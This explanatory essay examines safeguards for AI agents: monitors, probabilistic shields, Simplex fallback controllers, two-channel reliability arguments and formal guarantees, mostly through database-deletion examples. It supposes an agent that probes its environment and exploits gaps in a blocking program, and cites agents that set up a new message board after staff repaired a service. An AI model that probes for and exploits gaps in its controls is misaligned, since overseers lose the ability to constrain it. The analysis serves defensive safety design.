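Suppose a company's agents would wrongly delete ten databases a year. A monitor that stops 95% of these deletions leaves one permanent loss every two years. If the company instead makes every deletion recoverable, and recovery fails once in 1,000 attempts, it will lose a database permanently about once a century.

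| Arrangement | Permanent losses |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | Ten a year |
| Monitor that stops 95% of wrongful deletions | One every two years |
| Recoverable deletion, with recovery failing independently once in 1,000 times | One a century |
| Both, if their failures are also independent | One in 2,000 years |
| Recoverable deletion, but the agent also destroys the backup in 5% of cases | About one every two years |

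The last row shows how much recovery depends on the backups being independent of the agent. An agent that misunderstands an instruction to "clear out old data" may delete the database and its backups for the same reason. If it deletes both in only one case in 20, recovery is no better than the monitor. The backups therefore need to be stored where the agent has no permission to change them, ideally under the control of software that shares nothing with the agent.

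Recovery also takes time. If each recovery takes four hours, the company still has ten four-hour outages a year. The monitor would reduce that to one every two years, so a company that cannot tolerate the outages needs the monitor as well.

### Computing which actions are safe

Whether an action is dangerous can depend on the situation. Deleting one of five backups is harmless, but deleting the only one may be disastrous. A shield is a program that works out which actions are acceptable in each situation and blocks the rest. Designers build one in three steps:

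1. They write a safety rule that divides the possible states of the system into safe and unsafe ones.
2. They obtain a model of the environment, which gives the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′.
3. A program calculates, for every state and action, the best chance of staying safe over the next h steps. The shield permits only actions for which this chance is high enough.

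The calculation works backwards from the last step. If S(s′, h − 1) is the best achievable chance of staying safe for h − 1 more steps from state s′, and is zero when s′ is already unsafe, then the chance after taking action a in state s is

S(s, a, h) = sum over all s′ of T(s, a, s′) × S(s′, h − 1)

For backups, the rule might be to keep the chance of having no readable copy below 1 in 1,000. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of being unreadable. If there are three copies, the shield lets the agent delete one, because the chance that both remaining copies are unreadable is 1 in 10,000. If there are only two, it blocks the deletion, because the chance that the one remaining copy is unreadable is 1 in 100.

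Shielding can greatly reduce an agent's reward, as *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) found in several simulated tasks. The shields were told which transitions were possible but had to learn the probabilities from experience. Normally, they permitted an action only if the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. In one task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one. Without a shield, it earned an average reward of 9.57, but 40.1% of its runs were unsafe. Adding a shield eliminated the unsafe runs but cut the average reward by almost half, to 5.12.

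In another task, the agent collected rewards near a gravity well that could pull it in. Without a shield, it earned 30.35 and almost every run was unsafe. A shield that knew the true probabilities reduced the reward to 19.86 and the share of unsafe runs to 4.5%. With a shield that had to learn the probabilities, the agent was about as safe but earned only 8.27. More than half of the lost reward therefore came from the designers' limited knowledge of the environment, and better knowledge could recover it.

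Shielding does not always reduce performance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grid where an agent had to reach a goal without slipping into lava. Shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely slipped into the lava. An unshielded agent also learned to earn reasonable rewards, but it kept slipping.

The largest environment in Brorholt and colleagues' experiments had 2,000 states. A company's mailboxes, files and customer accounts have too many states to list, so a shield for an office agent has to cover something much narrower, such as the number of backups or the balance of an account.

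### Keeping a simple controller in reserve

Some systems will drift into danger unless someone acts, so blocking actions is not enough to keep them safe. A moving car, for example, needs something to apply the brakes. Run-time assurance addresses this by pairing a capable but unverifiable controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered.

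*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a high-performance controller, a safe controller and a safety monitor that switches between them. Engineers first work out the set of states from which the safe controller can certainly recover. The high-performance controller runs the system while it stays within that set. The monitor has to switch to the safe controller before the system leaves the set, because outside it even the safe controller may fail. This monitor only has to check whether recovery is still possible, whereas one that looks for signs of confusion has to judge whether the high-performance controller is working properly.

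For a software agent, the safe controller could be a short program that cancels unfinished changes and restores the last snapshot of the database. The system is recoverable while the snapshot is intact and nothing has left the company. Once the agent has emailed 10,000 customers the wrong prices, restoring the database does not undo the harm, so the system has to switch to the safe controller before the emails go out.

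*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested a version for self-driving cars. The researchers made a simulated car's learned driving system miss a stationary obstacle in its lane, and the car crashed in all ten runs. It did not crash in any of the ten runs with an added safety layer that detected obstacles geometrically and could brake.

When the obstacle was instead in a neighbouring lane, where it was harmless, the learned system alone finished the route in all ten runs. With the safety layer, the car finished only once, because the layer treated the nearby obstacle as a threat and stopped the car. If missed obstacles beside the lane were ten times as common as missed obstacles ahead, this layer would make about nine needless stops for each crash it prevented.

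The researchers got the car to finish more runs by letting the safety layer use the learned system's lane estimates. The car then finished seven runs out of ten and still never crashed. But the safety layer now relied on a network that nobody had verified. Bansal and colleagues argue that this does not weaken the original guarantee, which covered only failures to detect obstacles and already excluded faulty lane detection. The guarantee also assumed that sensors worked and obstacles stood still. They did not test what happens when the lane estimate is wrong.

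Designers may also accept smaller safety margins to keep a system useful. Nesti and colleagues tested a small rover in a corridor about two metres wide and kept its safety zones narrow at the sides, because wider ones would have caused many needless stops. They considered this acceptable because the network could not normally command speeds above one metre per second.

### When the model is wrong

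Shields and Simplex both rely on a model of what will happen next, and small errors in the model can matter a great deal. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a Simplex system for a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. They described the robot's error with just two quantities, its distance from the path and the direction it was facing. They introduced steering faults and checked whether the safe controller took over in time.

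In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety analysis, the robot stayed within the limit in all 4,000 runs when it looked ahead by a single control step of 0.05 seconds. With the same setting, the real robot strayed by as much as 11.4 metres. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. With a lookahead of 15 steps, the robot stayed within 0.7 metres in every test.

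The researchers remedied this by widening the safety margin. They found the right width by experiment rather than proof, which was possible because the robot's failures were easy to cause and measure. A company cannot as easily cause hundreds of real database losses to learn how wide its margins should be, but it can run tests on copies of its databases.

A shield can also miss a danger beyond its horizon. In Brorholt and colleagues' task with two roads, shields with horizons of 75 steps or fewer permitted the dangerous road, and as many runs were unsafe as with no shield. Near the gravity well, extending the horizon from 6 steps to 200 cut unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

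Designers can allow for uncertainty by giving the shield a range for each probability and having it assume the worst case in that range. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that shields built on single best estimates can violate the safety rule, and gives a method that uses ranges to avoid this with high confidence. But assuming the worst case is not always safest. In an aircraft task, Brorholt and colleagues found that a cautious shield kept the agent on an imperfect route it knew well, because routes it had rarely tried looked riskier than they were.

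### A simple channel that may be perfect

Two complex safeguards often fail together, as the experiments with separately written programs and different language models showed, so we cannot simply multiply their failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplication is valid, but it requires one of the two channels to be so simple that it may contain no relevant faults.

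They took the idea from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. It was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The second is much simpler and does not depend on software, so engineers might reasonably argue that its design has no faults.

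Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Either channel can prevent the harm, so the system fails only if both fail. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

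The multiplication is valid because B is either perfect or imperfect before the demand arrives, and its imperfection does not make A more likely to fail on that demand. With two ordinary channels, however, a demand that causes one to fail is more likely than average to be difficult, and so more likely to cause the other to fail.

Suppose A is an AI agent that tries to delete the last copy of a database in one task in 1,000, and B is a short program, outside the agent's control, that is meant to block any such command. After checking and testing B, the company believes there is a 1% chance that it has a fault. The probability of losing the last copy on any given task is then at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000.

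This figure averages a 99% chance that B never fails and a 1% chance that it fails as often as once in 1,000 tasks. Over a million tasks, the company should expect either no losses or up to 1,000, rather than a steady ten. Running the same program beside every agent does not spread this risk, because either all the copies are perfect or all of them have the same flaw.

The result depends on several assumptions:

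- Either channel can prevent the harm without help from the other.
- The failure rate of A comes from tests that match real use, with a reliable way to recognise failures.
- "Perfect" means that B never allows the harm, not merely that it meets its written specification.
- No common cause can defeat both channels.

Littlewood and Rushby do not expect the last assumption to hold exactly, so they add a probability C that something defeats both. This could be a shared sensor or a mistaken requirement. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, give the example of two flight-control channels that both meet their deadline for responding, when the deadline itself is too slow for stable flight. The limit becomes

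C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

If C is 1 in 100,000, the lowest figure British nuclear regulators will normally accept for common causes, the agent's risk doubles to about 1 in 50,000 tasks. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* works through the case where p_B is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100. This tenfold reduction in p_B lowers the total only to about 1.1 in 100,000, because common causes account for nearly all the remaining risk.

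Unlike a reactor's protection system, an AI agent could also break the independence between A and B. Suppose the agent tests the limits of its environment and returns to any gap it finds. If B is perfect, the agent attempts a forbidden deletion in one task in 1,000, but if B has a gap, the agent exploits it in one task in ten. The calculation must then use the rate that applies when B is flawed, which raises the limit before adding C from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The OpenAI agents that set up a new message board after staff had repaired the service show that this risk is realistic. A company can reduce the risk by stopping an agent after its first blocked attempt, so that it can't keep looking for gaps.

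### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of argument to everything an AI system might do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of highly capable systems should provide a quantitative safety guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If a full proof is impossible, the guarantee may instead be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

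For an agent that manages a database, the world model would describe what each command does and how backups work. The specification might require that a complete copy less than a day old always exists. The verifier would have to show that no sequence of commands available to the agent could break this rule.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but fewer than 0.4% failed per decade once engineers had a better theory of structures.

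Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would prefer developers to spend their time working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules from which to derive such proofs, and is therefore very sceptical that proofs will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. A reply from a supporter of the approach, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls these the two most substantive critiques.

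The delivery robot example supports the critics, since a model with only two quantities was wrong enough to turn a one-metre limit into an eleven-metre error. Their objection is much weaker when the modelled world is software, because people wrote the database and decided what its commands do, so they can inspect the rules instead of inferring them. A guarantee that an agent cannot delete the last backup is therefore much more realistic than one that it will never harm anyone.

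In 2026 AI systems produced long mathematical proofs that computers could check, which weakens the objection that formal proof takes too much expert labour. If proofs become easy to produce, a company could verify hundreds of small programs like the one that protects the last copy. The agent's policy is harder to verify. Bansal and colleagues note that methods for proving properties of neural networks do not yet scale to the large networks in modern driving systems. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, making proofs easier to produce reduces p_B but does little to reduce C, because a proof cannot show that the requirement was the right one.

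To prove that an agent is safe, people first have to say what counts as harm, whereas mathematicians usually know exactly what statement they want to prove. Suppose a company proves that at least one copy of its database always exists. An agent could empty every copy without breaking the rule. If the company adds that the copy must be complete and recent, the agent could still overwrite every price with the wrong one and then back up the result. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally, and suggest using several specifications or definitions specific to a particular use. Either would help, but people would still have to think of the harms to include.

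### Harm through permitted actions

An agent can still do harm within a perfectly enforced limit. An agent allowed to read customer records and send emails can leak the records, although each permission is reasonable on its own. An agent with a $1,000 limit per payment can pay a forged invoice for $5,000 in five instalments, unless a second limit covers the total.

Such combinations multiply quickly as an agent gains permissions, but a company can avoid many of them by splitting the work between agents. If one agent reads customer records, another sends emails, and only an order number and a delivery date pass between them, the second agent has no private records to leak. However, it also cannot answer a customer's question about anything else.

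Limits on authority don't help much when the agent's job requires the same action that could cause harm. A company that uses an agent to approve refunds cannot take away that power, and a wrong approval uses the same command as a right one. The company can cap the amount and delay the payment, but it then depends on a person or another system to notice the mistake during the delay.

### What restriction costs

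The cost depends heavily on how precisely a company can separate dangerous actions from harmless ones. Suppose its agents perform 10,000 tasks a month, of which 200 involve deleting something, and a person needs two minutes to approve each request. Approving every task would take 333 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs. Approving only deletions would take less than seven hours. If the company also made 180 of the deletions recoverable and let those go ahead without approval, approving the other 20 would take 40 minutes.

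There is a case for making agents' actions reversible where possible and asking for approval only where it is not, which also keeps requests few enough for people to read properly. If a company restricts agents too much, staff may share their own passwords with them to get work done, which would remove the limits without anyone having decided to.

Some safeguards make the system more complex, as Perrow warned. Jäger and colleagues gave their robot two recovery controllers, one able to recover from larger errors and the other faster. With a lookahead of ten steps, the robot stayed within the limit in all 86 interventions that used a single controller. When it could switch between them, it broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions. The researchers traced these violations to direct switches to the faster controller during a recovery. The problem therefore came from combining the controllers,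 although the numbers are small.

Littlewood and Rushby describe a more serious case. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks that supplied them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks, and the aircraft used whichever one it rated healthier. That computer generated the right commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could generate a warning, but the warning computer discarded that warning unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended that the separate device should always be able to trigger the warning.
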